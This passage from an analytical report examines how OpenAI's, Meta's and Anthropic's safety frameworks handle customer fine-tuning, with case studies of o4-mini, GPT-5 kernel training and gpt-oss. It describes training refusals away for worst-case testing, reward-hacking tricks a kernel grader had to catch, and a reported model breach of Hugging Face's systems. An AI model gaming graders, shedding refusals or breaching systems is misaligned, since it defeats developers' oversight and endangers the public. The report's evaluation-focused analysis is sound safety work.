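They then ask whether the Capabilities Report still reasonably applies. One person says that most customers will train the model to write in their house style, and that four points is a comfortable margin. Another says that biotech companies will train it on the same kind of problem as the test. The framework does not specify how large the margin should be. If the first person persuades the others, the company opens fine-tuning without a new test.

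If they cannot agree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. Suppose it finds that the framework applies. The testers must then choose which version to test. The base model scores 56% again, and a version they train for two weeks on public biology data scores 63%. A drug company with years of private results might train one that scores higher still, but without its data the testers can only guess.

The tuned version has passed the indicative threshold with 63%. The group can conclude that it has reached High or ask for a deep dive, perhaps a study of how well novices perform laboratory tasks with its help. That study may take months, during which the sales team has to wait, and cost far more than the automated tests.

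If the group settles on High, the company needs a Safeguards Report for the fine-tuning service. OpenAI lists fine-tuning access among the conditions a developer can vary by customer, so the company could restrict the service to vetted customers. It could also filter what tuned models produce, or refuse jobs in biology. Because the company assesses deployments under the framework, it could arguably keep selling the base model as before and apply the new safeguards only to fine-tuning. The group recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

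A more cautious company might have avoided much of this by treating the model as High from the start. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule the possibility out. That would be a reasonable choice here, given the score of 56% and the lack of tests on fine-tuned versions. The strong safeguards would then already exist when the company opened fine-tuning, and it would need to check whether they still worked on tuned models.

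### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI (2026) published a second set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026 to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, including those of California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go further than the law requires.

The newer document covers updates to the Model Report, in which OpenAI records its risk assessment and safeguards. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will complete a new risk assessment and then update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". Examples include material changes to a model's capabilities through further post-training (any training after the initial training on large amounts of data), serious incidents,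 and new uses or integrations that materially increase risk.

Fine-tuning is a form of post-training, but OpenAI does not say whether fine-tuning by customers counts. Counting it fits the purpose of the rule better. Tuned versions are one of the ways people use the model, so a dangerous increase in their capabilities raises the risk from the model's use, and an attacker can use a tuned version whether or not the Model Report describes it. The argument against counting it is that the Model Report describes the base model, which a customer's fine-tuning leaves unchanged.

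OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models. It lists three situations in which it will not consider an update necessary:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month
- the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

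The six-month review is useful because it does not depend on anyone noticing a problem. But it could miss gains from fine-tuning, because the base model's capabilities may be the same after six months even if customers have learned to make much more capable versions of it. The risk also remains if a newer model is coming but customers can keep tuning the older one.

Between full assessments, OpenAI may run "lighter-touch" evaluations to see whether it needs more safeguards or a new report. It might do so when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that the risk has materially changed. These optional checks would suit fine-tuning well because OpenAI could train the base model on a few demanding datasets, rerun the automated tests, and begin a full assessment only if the scores rose sharply.

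The document also says that when OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might stop holding. If the testers had not trained the model for dangerous skills, they could record at release that they reached their conclusion assuming no fine-tuning access. A product team that later wanted to offer fine-tuning would then know that it needed a new assessment, without debating what is "reasonably applicable".

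### OpenAI's plans to rewrite the framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is due for replacement. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) said that the company needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI is making the change because an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a different model, Astra, showed signs of reaching the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High.

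The measures OpenAI described in August mostly concern its own research. They include stricter isolation of models during training, more monitoring and stronger evidence that models behave as intended. OpenAI did not mention fine-tuning by customers, so it is unclear whether the rewrite will settle the conflicts in version 2.

When OpenAI wrote version 2 of the framework, it expected to update it before any of its models reached Critical. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, rated Astra as Critical but still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. OpenAI released the model two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026). The 2025 clauses on fine-tuning therefore seem to have still been in force when OpenAI released what was then its most capable model.

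### Meta's rule on fine-tuning services

Meta deals with hosted fine-tuning mainly through its testing requirements. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, covers models that Meta is considering releasing as open weights or with a fine-tuning API, which lets customers train the model. Before either kind of release, Meta's testers will train the model in the relevant dangerous domains and try to find the upper limit of what it can do. Meta also tests its safeguards on the assumption that attackers with either kind of access can change the model's behaviour through further training.

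Meta's rules for cybersecurity show the effect most clearly. Testers give the model simple hacking challenges and estimate how likely it is to solve one at least once in ten attempts. If the estimate is below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk as high and delays deployment until it has run more realistic tests.

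Meta applies this rule separately to each planned form of deployment. For a service that allows fine-tuning, Meta also counts what the model can do after fine-tuning. Suppose a model reached at most 70% in any category before fine-tuning and 78% in one category afterwards. Meta could offer the model for ordinary use without the harder tests, but would have to run them before letting customers fine-tune it.

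Meta is less explicit about what happens if it starts offering fine-tuning for a model already on sale. It publishes a new preparedness report, its equivalent of OpenAI's reports, for new models, for updates that use substantially more computing power or cross a risk threshold, and for changes that materially increase dangerous capabilities. It also promises to update a report when a change in circumstances materially alters the risk, and gives the example of a move from a closed model to open weights. A new fine-tuning service would fit that description, but Meta does not mention it there.

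Like OpenAI, Meta exempts small changes. Meta presumes that a model with "non-material" fine-tuning has the same risk rating as the original, and it requires at least equivalent safeguards. Such versions of a high-risk model would therefore keep its protections. OpenAI's footnote does not address this case. But Meta does not define "non-material", and it applies the term to changes that increase dangerous capabilities, so someone still has to decide how large an increase counts as material.

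| Framework | Names customer fine-tuning? | What prompts a new assessment or report | Must testers fine-tune the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework beta (2023) | No | Effective compute more than doubles, a major algorithmic breakthrough, or another non-trivial change in capability | Yes, for each kind of misuse |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 (2025) | Yes, as a change in access | A new frontier model, an unexpected gain in capability, or a change in access that makes a report no longer reasonably applicable | Given as an example for released weights; hosted fine-tuning not mentioned |
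| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | No | Grounds to believe the basis for accepting the risk is materially undermined; OpenAI also considers an update every six months | Not specified |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework version 2 (2026) | Yes, in its rules for testing | A new model, a major update, a material gain in dangerous capability, or a change that materially alters the risk | Yes, if Meta might release the weights or a fine-tuning API |

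Under Meta's approach, the testers in the worked example would have seen the 63% score and caught the problem at the start, if the company had considered a fine-tuning service before release. OpenAI's trigger is better suited to a company that changes its plans later. A developer could adopt both rules, which would add little work for a model whose fine-tuned scores stayed far below the threshold.

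Meta's standard for refusals could be harder to meet once customers can fine-tune. In biology, for example, Meta requires safe responses to at least 80% of requests in the BioTIER test, and to at least 40% under typical attacks. If Meta counted fine-tuning on harmful examples as one of those attacks, a model that relied on refusals alone might well fail. Meta would then need to show that it could block the harmful training or filter the tuned model's answers.

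### Anthropic's broader safety argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their safeguards are adequate. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the argument should show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through "their usage of product surfaces" or by stealing the weights. A fine-tuning service is presumably a product surface, so a developer that offered one would have to include it in the argument.

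Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations regardless of what its competitors do. Its own plan for such models includes classifier guards, which are filters that can block dangerous exchanges. These have an advantage over trained refusals because they are separate from the model, so a customer who changes its weights does not change them. The host would still have to apply the filter to every tuned model and check that it recognises dangerous answers from models with new skills.

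Anthropic also suggests that a developer could write one analysis for a broad category of models instead of one for each release. This could work well for fine-tuning, where a separate analysis of every customer's model would be impractical. The analysis would have to hold for the most dangerous model a customer could make with the service, and the developer would need to do some fine-tuning of its own to estimate how capable that model could be.

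## Reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini and GPT-5

On 16 April 2025, the day after the date on version 2 of the framework, OpenAI published the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the first models it launched under the new rules. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In May, OpenAI let customers train o4-mini with reinforcement fine-tuning, which gave it occasion to apply its rule on fine-tuning access. A smaller group later gained the same access to GPT-5, and one company in that group, Makora, published a detailed account of how much the model improved.

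### The training loop

A reinforcement fine-tuning job repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts the same task several times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. The grader scores each attempt, usually between 0 and 1.
3. The training program adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce the attempts that scored well, including the reasoning in them, and less likely to produce the others.
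4. The adjusted model attempts further tasks, and the cycle starts again.

In *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, a talk about OpenAI's service, OpenAI staff members Zi and Hang describe reinforcement fine-tuning as letting the model generate its own training data. Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model towards each word of an answer that the customer supplied. Reinforcement fine-tuning gives a whole attempt one score, so the choices that led to that score have to be identified through training. If attempts at a physics problem tend to score higher when the model checks its units, training will make it check them more often, even though nobody told it to.

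The loop can only strengthen something the model already does. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*, a guide for customers, recommends starting with a task that the model can solve occasionally. If every attempt scores zero, the training has nothing to reinforce. Suppose a job samples eight attempts per task. A model that succeeds one time in 20 will get at least one attempt right on about a third of the tasks (1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34), which gives the training something to build on, compared with fewer than one task in 100 for a model that succeeds one time in 1,000. Partial credit helps because the grader can then score a near miss higher than a hopeless attempt.

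A model that solves a dangerous task 5% of the time in a capability test may look safe to release, but a customer with a suitable grader could use reinforcement fine-tuning to raise that rate.

Microsoft suggests reinforcement fine-tuning for cases where labelled examples are limited. A shortage of published examples in a dangerous field therefore hinders this method less than it hinders supervised fine-tuning.

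The obstacle is the grader, which has to work without a person checking each answer. A program can confirm in seconds that code runs or that an attack on a practice server succeeded, but it can't confirm that a laboratory protocol would work. For a protocol, a grader could compare the model's plan with an expert's marking scheme. Reinforcement fine-tuning can therefore probably improve a model's skills more easily in cybersecurity and AI research than in biology, the other area that OpenAI tracks.

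### How access widened

OpenAI first offered the method to selected partners in December 2024, as part of a research programme, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*. In a demonstration, OpenAI trained o1-mini, a small reasoning model, to identify the gene responsible for a condition. A summary on image-to-notes.vercel.app reports that the model's first choice was right 17% of the time before training and 31% afterwards. The larger o1 scored 25% without this training. If those figures are right, a developer can't assume that a small model will keep performing worse than larger ones once customers can train it.

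In May 2025, OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini to verified organisations. VentureBeat reported a price of $100 per hour of training, with a 50% discount for customers who shared their data. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1* listed security, law and finance among the specialised fields the service was meant for.

To verify an organisation, someone on the account had to upload photos of their ID and face. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post by an early user, says the check was fast and acceptance was immediate. This check gives OpenAI a person to hold responsible and may deter some bad actors. It does not establish what the customer wants the model for, or whether the customer can be trusted with a version that is better at biology or hacking.

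The same post describes limits that had more effect on what customers could train. The model gave one reply per task and could not act, see the result and try again. Graders written in Python ran without internet access, and customers could start only four jobs a day by default. Customers could therefore train o4-mini on self-contained coding problems, but not on attacking a practice network over many steps.

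OpenAI later removed the first of these limits in a version called Agent RFT. As Zi and Hang explain, the model can call the customer's own tools during training, and a program on the customer's server can act as the grader. They say this was the first time OpenAI had let its models interact with the outside world while training them for customers. The grader only has to send OpenAI a number, so the customer can keep its scoring method private. Agent RFT is arguably a larger change in access than the original release of reinforcement fine-tuning, because customers can train a model on long tasks and OpenAI knows less about what the training rewards.

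In October 2025, OpenAI announced general availability of reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini, along with a further private beta, according to youngju.dev (2026). Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* also lists the method as generally available for o4-mini, but still in private preview for GPT-5.

### What the first customers reported

OpenAI advertised the o4-mini service with results from early customers, and VentureBeat summarised those results. Some are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's selections that are correct with the share of all correct items that it finds.

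| Customer | Task | Baseline | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyKit | Moderating content | F1 of 86% | F1 of 90% |
| Ambience | Assigning medical codes | Physicians | 12 points above the physicians |
| Accordance | Analysing tax questions | Not given | Accuracy up 39% |
| Harvey | Extracting citations from legal documents | Not given | F1 up 20% |
| Runloop | Writing code for Stripe, a payments company | Not given | 12% improvement |
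| Milo | Scheduling | Not given | 25 points higher in complex cases |

Most of these figures are hard to interpret without a starting score. A 39% gain in accuracy could mean a rise from 10% to 14% or from 60% to 83%, and a safety assessor would draw different conclusions from each.

Ambience Healthcare compared its tuned model with 18 board-certified physicians, using cases that at least four expert clinicians had labelled by consensus, and reported a relative improvement of 27% over the physicians. If this is the same comparison as the 12-point lead, the physicians scored about 44% and the model about 56%. The result does not isolate the effect of tuning, because Ambience compared the model with physicians and not with the original o4-mini.

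The results for agents include better baselines. On a set of questions about financial reports, Zi and Hang had the model find the relevant document among 2,800, using at most ten tool calls. Its average score on held-out questions rose from 0.53 to 0.65 in about 50 training steps. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, trained a model to pick the files a programmer would need to edit. The model gained about 5 points from 100 examples and about 10 points from 1,000.

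Cosine, the company behind Genie, also returned to train an agent with more than 30 tools. Its grader gave no reward for code that failed the tests, so successes were rare early on. Cosine compensated with more computing power and larger batches, so that each batch still contained some successful attempts. A customer with enough money can therefore use the method on tasks where the base model seldom succeeds.

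Independent users were less impressed. TensorZero's *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?* compared tuned o4-mini with the original on data extraction, coding and customer service. It also included GPT-4.1 mini after supervised fine-tuning, which cost 100 to 700 times less. TensorZero, which sells tools for building AI applications, called the results "complicated" and expensive. The early user who described the identity check tried to train o4-mini to write better jokes on 300 topics, and the reward rose only slightly. OpenAI chose its examples to sell the service, so they are better evidence of what the method can do on a well-chosen task than of what a typical job achieves.

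### Makora's experiment with GPU kernels

*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara et al., 2026) is the most thorough public account of tuning GPT-5. A GPU kernel is a small program that performs a calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, on the chips that run AI models. The team at Makora gave GPT-5 a program written in PyTorch, a common toolkit for AI software, and asked for a kernel that produced the same output, written in Triton, a language for programming these chips.

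Good kernels for training are scarce because companies usually keep theirs private. Tehrani and colleagues contrast a public collection of 96 million Python samples with a kernel dataset of only 18,162. A compiler could generate more kernels, but a model trained to imitate a compiler would tend to inherit its limits. Reinforcement fine-tuning avoids both problems because it needs tasks and a way to score the answers, but no finished kernels.

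The team collected PyTorch programs from public repositories and removed any that closely resembled the test problems in meaning or wording. They used a language model to suggest realistic input sizes and rate each problem's difficulty from 0 to 5. This left 11,363 working examples. The team then kept problems that took between a millisecond and a second to run and had a difficulty above 2. They drew training sets of 100 and 1,000 problems from these, spread over 50 clusters for variety. Training on the full collection was still under way when the paper came out.

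The test set contained 264 problems from an expanded version of KernelBench, a public benchmark. The team had removed problems that a program could solve without doing the intended calculation and corrected inconsistent input sizes.

The grader gave a kernel zero if it failed to compile or if its output differed from the original program's by more than a small tolerance. It timed correct kernels over 100 runs and compared their speed with that of code from TorchInductor, PyTorch's standard compiler. The team also found six ways of cheating that the grader had to catch, such as calling PyTorch's existing operation and then passing the result through a kernel that merely copied it. One program checked that the code launched a kernel, and a separate copy of GPT-5 looked for subtler tricks. If a grader misses such tricks, the model can learn bad habits in training, some of which may spread beyond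 the task.

After training, the team also let the model test its kernels, look up earlier attempts in a database and search the web, with at most three tool calls per attempt. The model did not have these tools during training.

The reward for a correct kernel depended on its speed relative to the compiler's. The formula was sigmoid(1 + speedup − 1.8), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

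| Kernel | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | None | 0 |
| Correct, half the compiler's speed | sigmoid(−0.3) | 0.43 |
| Correct, equal speed | sigmoid(0.2) | 0.55 |
| Correct, triple speed | sigmoid(2.2) | 0.90 |

The reward rises most when a kernel goes from incorrect to correct, which gave the model an incentive to choose reliable designs over ambitious ones. A kernel that runs at triple speed but fails half the time receives an average reward of 0.45, while a reliable one that only matches the compiler receives 0.55.

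Replacing 1.8 with 4 would reverse that preference. The reliable kernel would earn 0.12, while the risky one would average 0.25. The training problems would be the same, so someone who examined only the customer's data could not tell that the model was learning to take more risks.

### How much GPT-5 improved

| System | Correct kernels | Faster than TorchInductor | Average speed relative to TorchInductor |
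|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one attempt | 43.7% | 14.8% | 0.73 |
| Tuned GPT-5, one attempt | 77.0% | 21.8% | 0.81 |
| Tuned GPT-5, three attempts | 83.7% | 27.4% | 0.77 |
| Tuned GPT-5, three attempts with tools | 91.3% | 27.6% | 0.82 |
| MakoraGenerate, the full agent | 97.4% | 72.9% | 2.12 |

The first two rows are the fairest measure of the training's effect. On the first attempt, tuned GPT-5 wrote correct kernels for about 203 of the 264 problems, up from about 115 before tuning. Speed improved much less, and the average kernel was still slower than the compiler's. Tehrani and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward, which did not strongly favour speed, and partly to the harder problems that only the tuned model could solve.

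The 97.4% in the last row comes from MakoraGenerate, which contains the tuned model but also generates many candidate kernels, keeps the fast ones and reuses them as starting points. As with Genie, there is no published score for the same software with the untuned model, so it is unknown how much the training contributed to that figure.

The paper also compares training sets of different sizes, using 166 of the test problems. Untuned GPT-5 solved 36.1% of these. Training on 100 problems drawn at random raised the score to 41.0%, and training on 1,000 raised it to 58.4%. Training on 100 problems from KernelBench itself raised it to 56.6%, almost as high as training on 1,000 did. A customer who knows exactly which skill it wants may therefore need very few examples.

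These figures don't fit with the headline result of 77.0%. The model trained on 1,000 problems solved about 97 of the 166, so even a perfect score on the other 98 would have brought it to only 74% of the full set. The two results must come from different runs or different test conditions. The comparison is still useful for judging the benefit of more data, but not for calculating the exact gain.

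Zi and Hang describe the same project slightly differently. They credit the results to about 100 prompts, mention seven tricks instead of six, and say the company beat the state of the art by about 72%. The paper reports only a modest gain from 100 random prompts, and its closest figure to 72% is the share of problems on which the full agent beat the compiler. The paper is the better source because it describes the test set and the method.

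When the Makora team tried reinforcement learning on smaller, open Qwen models, including one with 32 billion weights, the reward leveled off quickly. Tehrani and colleagues think those models could write kernels for too few problems to give the training enough to build on, whereas GPT-5 already knew the basics of Triton. Like Cosine's early attempt with GPT-3.5, the Qwen trials would have been a poor guide to what a stronger model could learn.

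### Whether the openings called for new assessments

The rule asks whether fine-tuning access makes a model's existing reports no longer reasonably applicable, and the two models started from different positions.

In the o4-mini system card, OpenAI (2025) placed the model below the High threshold in all three areas. But several tests suggested that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and the company expected them to reach that point soon. The testers had trained a version of o4-mini that did not refuse, but they warned that further fine-tuning could bring out behaviour they had not seen.

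That warning and the model's closeness to the threshold were good reasons for a new assessment in May. OpenAI's general test requires only a plausible chance of crossing a threshold. A customer with a set of expert-written biology questions could have trained o4-mini to answer them better, much as Ambience trained it on medical codes.

There were also reasons to expect the old report's conclusions to remain correct. On a test about faulty laboratory protocols, o4-mini scored below 42%, the median expert's score. Better answers to written questions might not have helped a novice in a laboratory, and the original fine-tuning service could not train the model through repeated interaction with an environment.

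OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of o4-mini already captured part of what reinforcement fine-tuning could do. The model had 12 attempts at each hacking challenge and solved 41% of the professional-level ones at least once. Reinforcement fine-tuning is best at making occasional successes reliable, so a score over 12 attempts is a more cautious guide to what a fine-tuned model could do than a score on the first attempt. But o4-mini could not complete either of two simulated network attacks without being given code for the solution, and the card does not show how far training on similar networks would have changed that.

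GPT-5 was in a better position in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company treated the thinking model as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Customers reach this model through the API, the interface that connects their software to OpenAI's models, so the strong safeguards were in place before anyone outside OpenAI tuned it.

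Some of those safeguards are separate from the model's weights. One program picks out conversations about biology, and a second model checks whether a response is safe to show. If OpenAI ran both on customers' tuned versions, a customer who weakened the model's refusals would still have had to get past them. The card says they cover all traffic to the thinking model, but does not mention tuned versions. The second model caught 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set of examples, so it could not fully replace refusals.

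GPT-5 remained below High in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so the same question remained open as for o4-mini. Neither model's system card includes a test of a customer-tuned version. OpenAI's guide to use cases and VentureBeat's report on the o4-mini launch do not mention a new assessment either. OpenAI revised the GPT-5 card in April 2026, but the new section concerns the model's written reasoning. The company may have assessed fine-tuning access for both models without announcing it. The case for publishing a result is stronger for o4-mini because it had no Safeguards Report.

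### What better kernels say about AI research

Makora's result is most relevant to AI self-improvement, one of the areas in which OpenAI had rated GPT-5 below High. Writing kernels is part of AI research because faster kernels let a company train and run models more cheaply. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models for catastrophic risks, includes a kernel task in its benchmark for AI research. Makora, an outside company, used at most 1,000 training problems to make GPT-5 much better at a skill that AI laboratories pay specialists for.

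The gain was in writing kernels, a part of research that is unusually easy to grade because a computer can check a kernel's output and time it within moments. Choosing a promising experiment or working out why a large training run has gone wrong can't be scored as quickly. OpenAI tested the thinking model on 20 problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day, and it solved 2%. Practice at writing kernels might help with a few such problems, but the Makora paper gives no reason to expect a large improvement.

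METR judged it unlikely that GPT-5 would speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. It expected this to stay true after some further development, as long as the improvement was no greater than that from o3 to GPT-5. METR measures improvement by the length of software tasks that a model completes half the time, which grew from about an hour and a half for o3 to two and a quarter hours for GPT-5. A rise of 33 points on kernels can't be converted into that measure, so it is unclear how the gain from fine-tuning compares with the improvement METR allowed for. It was probably much smaller, because the task was so narrow.

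OpenAI could have settled the matter fairly easily. It ran the training on its own servers, and most of its self-improvement tests are automatic, so it could have put a tuned model like Makora's through the same tests as the original. If the scores had barely changed, OpenAI would have had good evidence that the old report still applied. METR thought that, as models approached worrying levels of capability, assessors might need to rely more on fine-tuning to find out what the models can do.

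### OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service on 7 May 2026, three months after the Makora paper. Under OpenAI's timetable, organisations could create new jobs from 2 July 2026 only if they had used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The final cut-off for new jobs is 6 January 2027.

The notice gives no reason for the closure, and neither does the part of OpenAI's email that a customer quotes in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum. The customer guesses that OpenAI wants to save money. It would be a mistake to treat the closure as a safety decision without further evidence.

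Tuned versions of GPT-5 are due to shut down with their base model on 11 December 2026, and tuned versions of GPT-4o follow on 14 January 2027. OpenAI does not include o4-mini in its list of upcoming shutdowns. Some customers may be able to keep a tuned model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

The closure also does not end reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI's models. In April, three weeks before OpenAI turned new customers away, Microsoft (2026) added a global training option for o4-mini and more models that could serve as graders. Microsoft pauses a job when its cost reaches $5,000, but the customer can resume it with no further cost limit. The pause protects customers from an unexpected bill but does little to limit how capable a tuned model can become.

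Amazon introduced reinforcement fine-tuning for its own Nova models in December 2025 and extended it in February 2026 to two open-weight models, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B.

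## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b, on 5 August 2025. Before the release, it fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, then measured how capable it had become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning and describe it in unusual detail for a developer's test of its own model.

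OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company ran the test because it can't add safeguards or revoke access once the weights are public. Other developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused unsafe requests, which is of little use once someone has trained the refusals away. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that this problem had usually been ignored.

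### The imagined adversary and the training

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect data in a dangerous field, and at least $1 million for computing. They assumed this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Money alone might not be the obstacle, since training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The assumption therefore depends mainly on the attacker lacking the expertise to train such a model.

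OpenAI tested gpt-oss in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry because it saw "a plausible chance" that fine-tuning could bring the model to High in those areas. The general test in its framework uses the same words. OpenAI left out AI self-improvement because gpt-oss was not close to High there and it thought modest further training was unlikely to help much. Makora's later work on GPT-5 gives some reason to check that assumption, at least for narrow skills that a computer can grade.

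The training had two parts. In the first, the team used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. In the second, they trained one version in each field:

- The biology version practised with a web browser on public and internal science questions, and on laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors.
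- The cybersecurity version practised on 264 hacking-competition challenges, with a browser and a command line.

The team compared the tuned gpt-oss with o3 and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). The comparison with o3 mattered most because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so if the tuned gpt-oss could do no more than o3, it was probably below High too.

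### Large gains in biology, mostly from two sources

| Biology test | Expert scores | Tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts; level with the other open models |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (consensus) | Between the two; about level with o3 |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median); 54% (stricter baseline) | Below both; slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
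| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts; above the other open models |

The released model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored higher than the experts, so testing only the released version would have revealed almost nothing about its knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues report that the tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. In the model card, however, o3 scored highest on tacit knowledge, as well as on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. The paper used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card used the release version, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, and a one-point lead is weak evidence that either model is better.

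SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a browser. Domain training seems to have added less. Even after training on finding errors in laboratory procedures, the skill a novice with a failed experiment would need, the model still fell short of the experts. But the evidence comes from small tests. TroubleshootingBench had 52 questions, so each is worth about two percentage points, and OpenAI set the expert score from 12 people's results.

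### Small gains in cybersecurity

On professional-level hacking challenges, the tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but within the margin of error, and three points below o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The paper implies that some attempts succeeded when the models received hints, but the model card reports that none did.

Removing refusals and adding browsing had helped in biology but did little in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss already never refused in the cybersecurity tests. The tuned model didn't try to use the browser in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4% of them. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

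The small gain from OpenAI's 264 challenges is weak evidence that a customer with better-chosen tasks would also gain little, given what Cosine and Makora achieved by training for one specific skill.

The team tried other methods too, including supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by a stronger model. None added more than four points. They also estimated how often an attacker would have to retry, using this formula for the percentage of challenges solved at least once in *k* attempts:

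100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α reflects how much the attempts resemble each other. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would equal only 10 independent ones. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of some software for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

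### How the results affected the release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which came out during the tests, scored close enough to the tuned gpt-oss that OpenAI concluded the release would not be a significant advance. OpenAI did not fine-tune any of these rivals, so it probably underestimated them, which makes its conclusion conservative.

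The weakness of this argument is that if every developer compares its model with the latest open release, each can truthfully report a small step while together they reach High. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk. The comparison also becomes outdated quickly. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found in 2025 that open models trailed the frontier in cybersecurity by 6 to 10 months, and it found a narrower gap in later tests. A developer releasing an open model today would have much stronger open models to compare it with than OpenAI did.

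### What the outside reviewers asked for

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It added training data on errors in laboratory procedures and created TroubleshootingBench from procedures that are not available online. It also reran ProtocolQA because an earlier version had overestimated the models' performance. OpenAI has since used TroubleshootingBench to assess GPT-5.5 Instant, a hosted model.

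The main disagreement was about the High threshold. METR (2025) noted that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. ProtocolQA was the exception, so the finding that o3 was below High seemed to depend heavily on it. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI rejected this because dropping the test would have left a major gap. Without ProtocolQA or a replacement, o3 would have beaten the expert baseline on every test, and finding that gpt-oss resembled o3 would have been much less reassuring.

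METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it decides holistically, and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, which it did not share. The model card gives 36.4% as the indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench, but not how many tests a model must pass to be rated High or fail to be ruled out. METR counted its request as only partly met. Outsiders can check that the tuned gpt-oss scored about as well as o3, but they can't tell how close either model was to High.

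OpenAI also limited the review by considering only suggestions that it could carry out in 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. Under a non-disclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper. METR says its conclusions did not change. It published the account on 23 October, eleven weeks after the release.

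### What the tests could have missed

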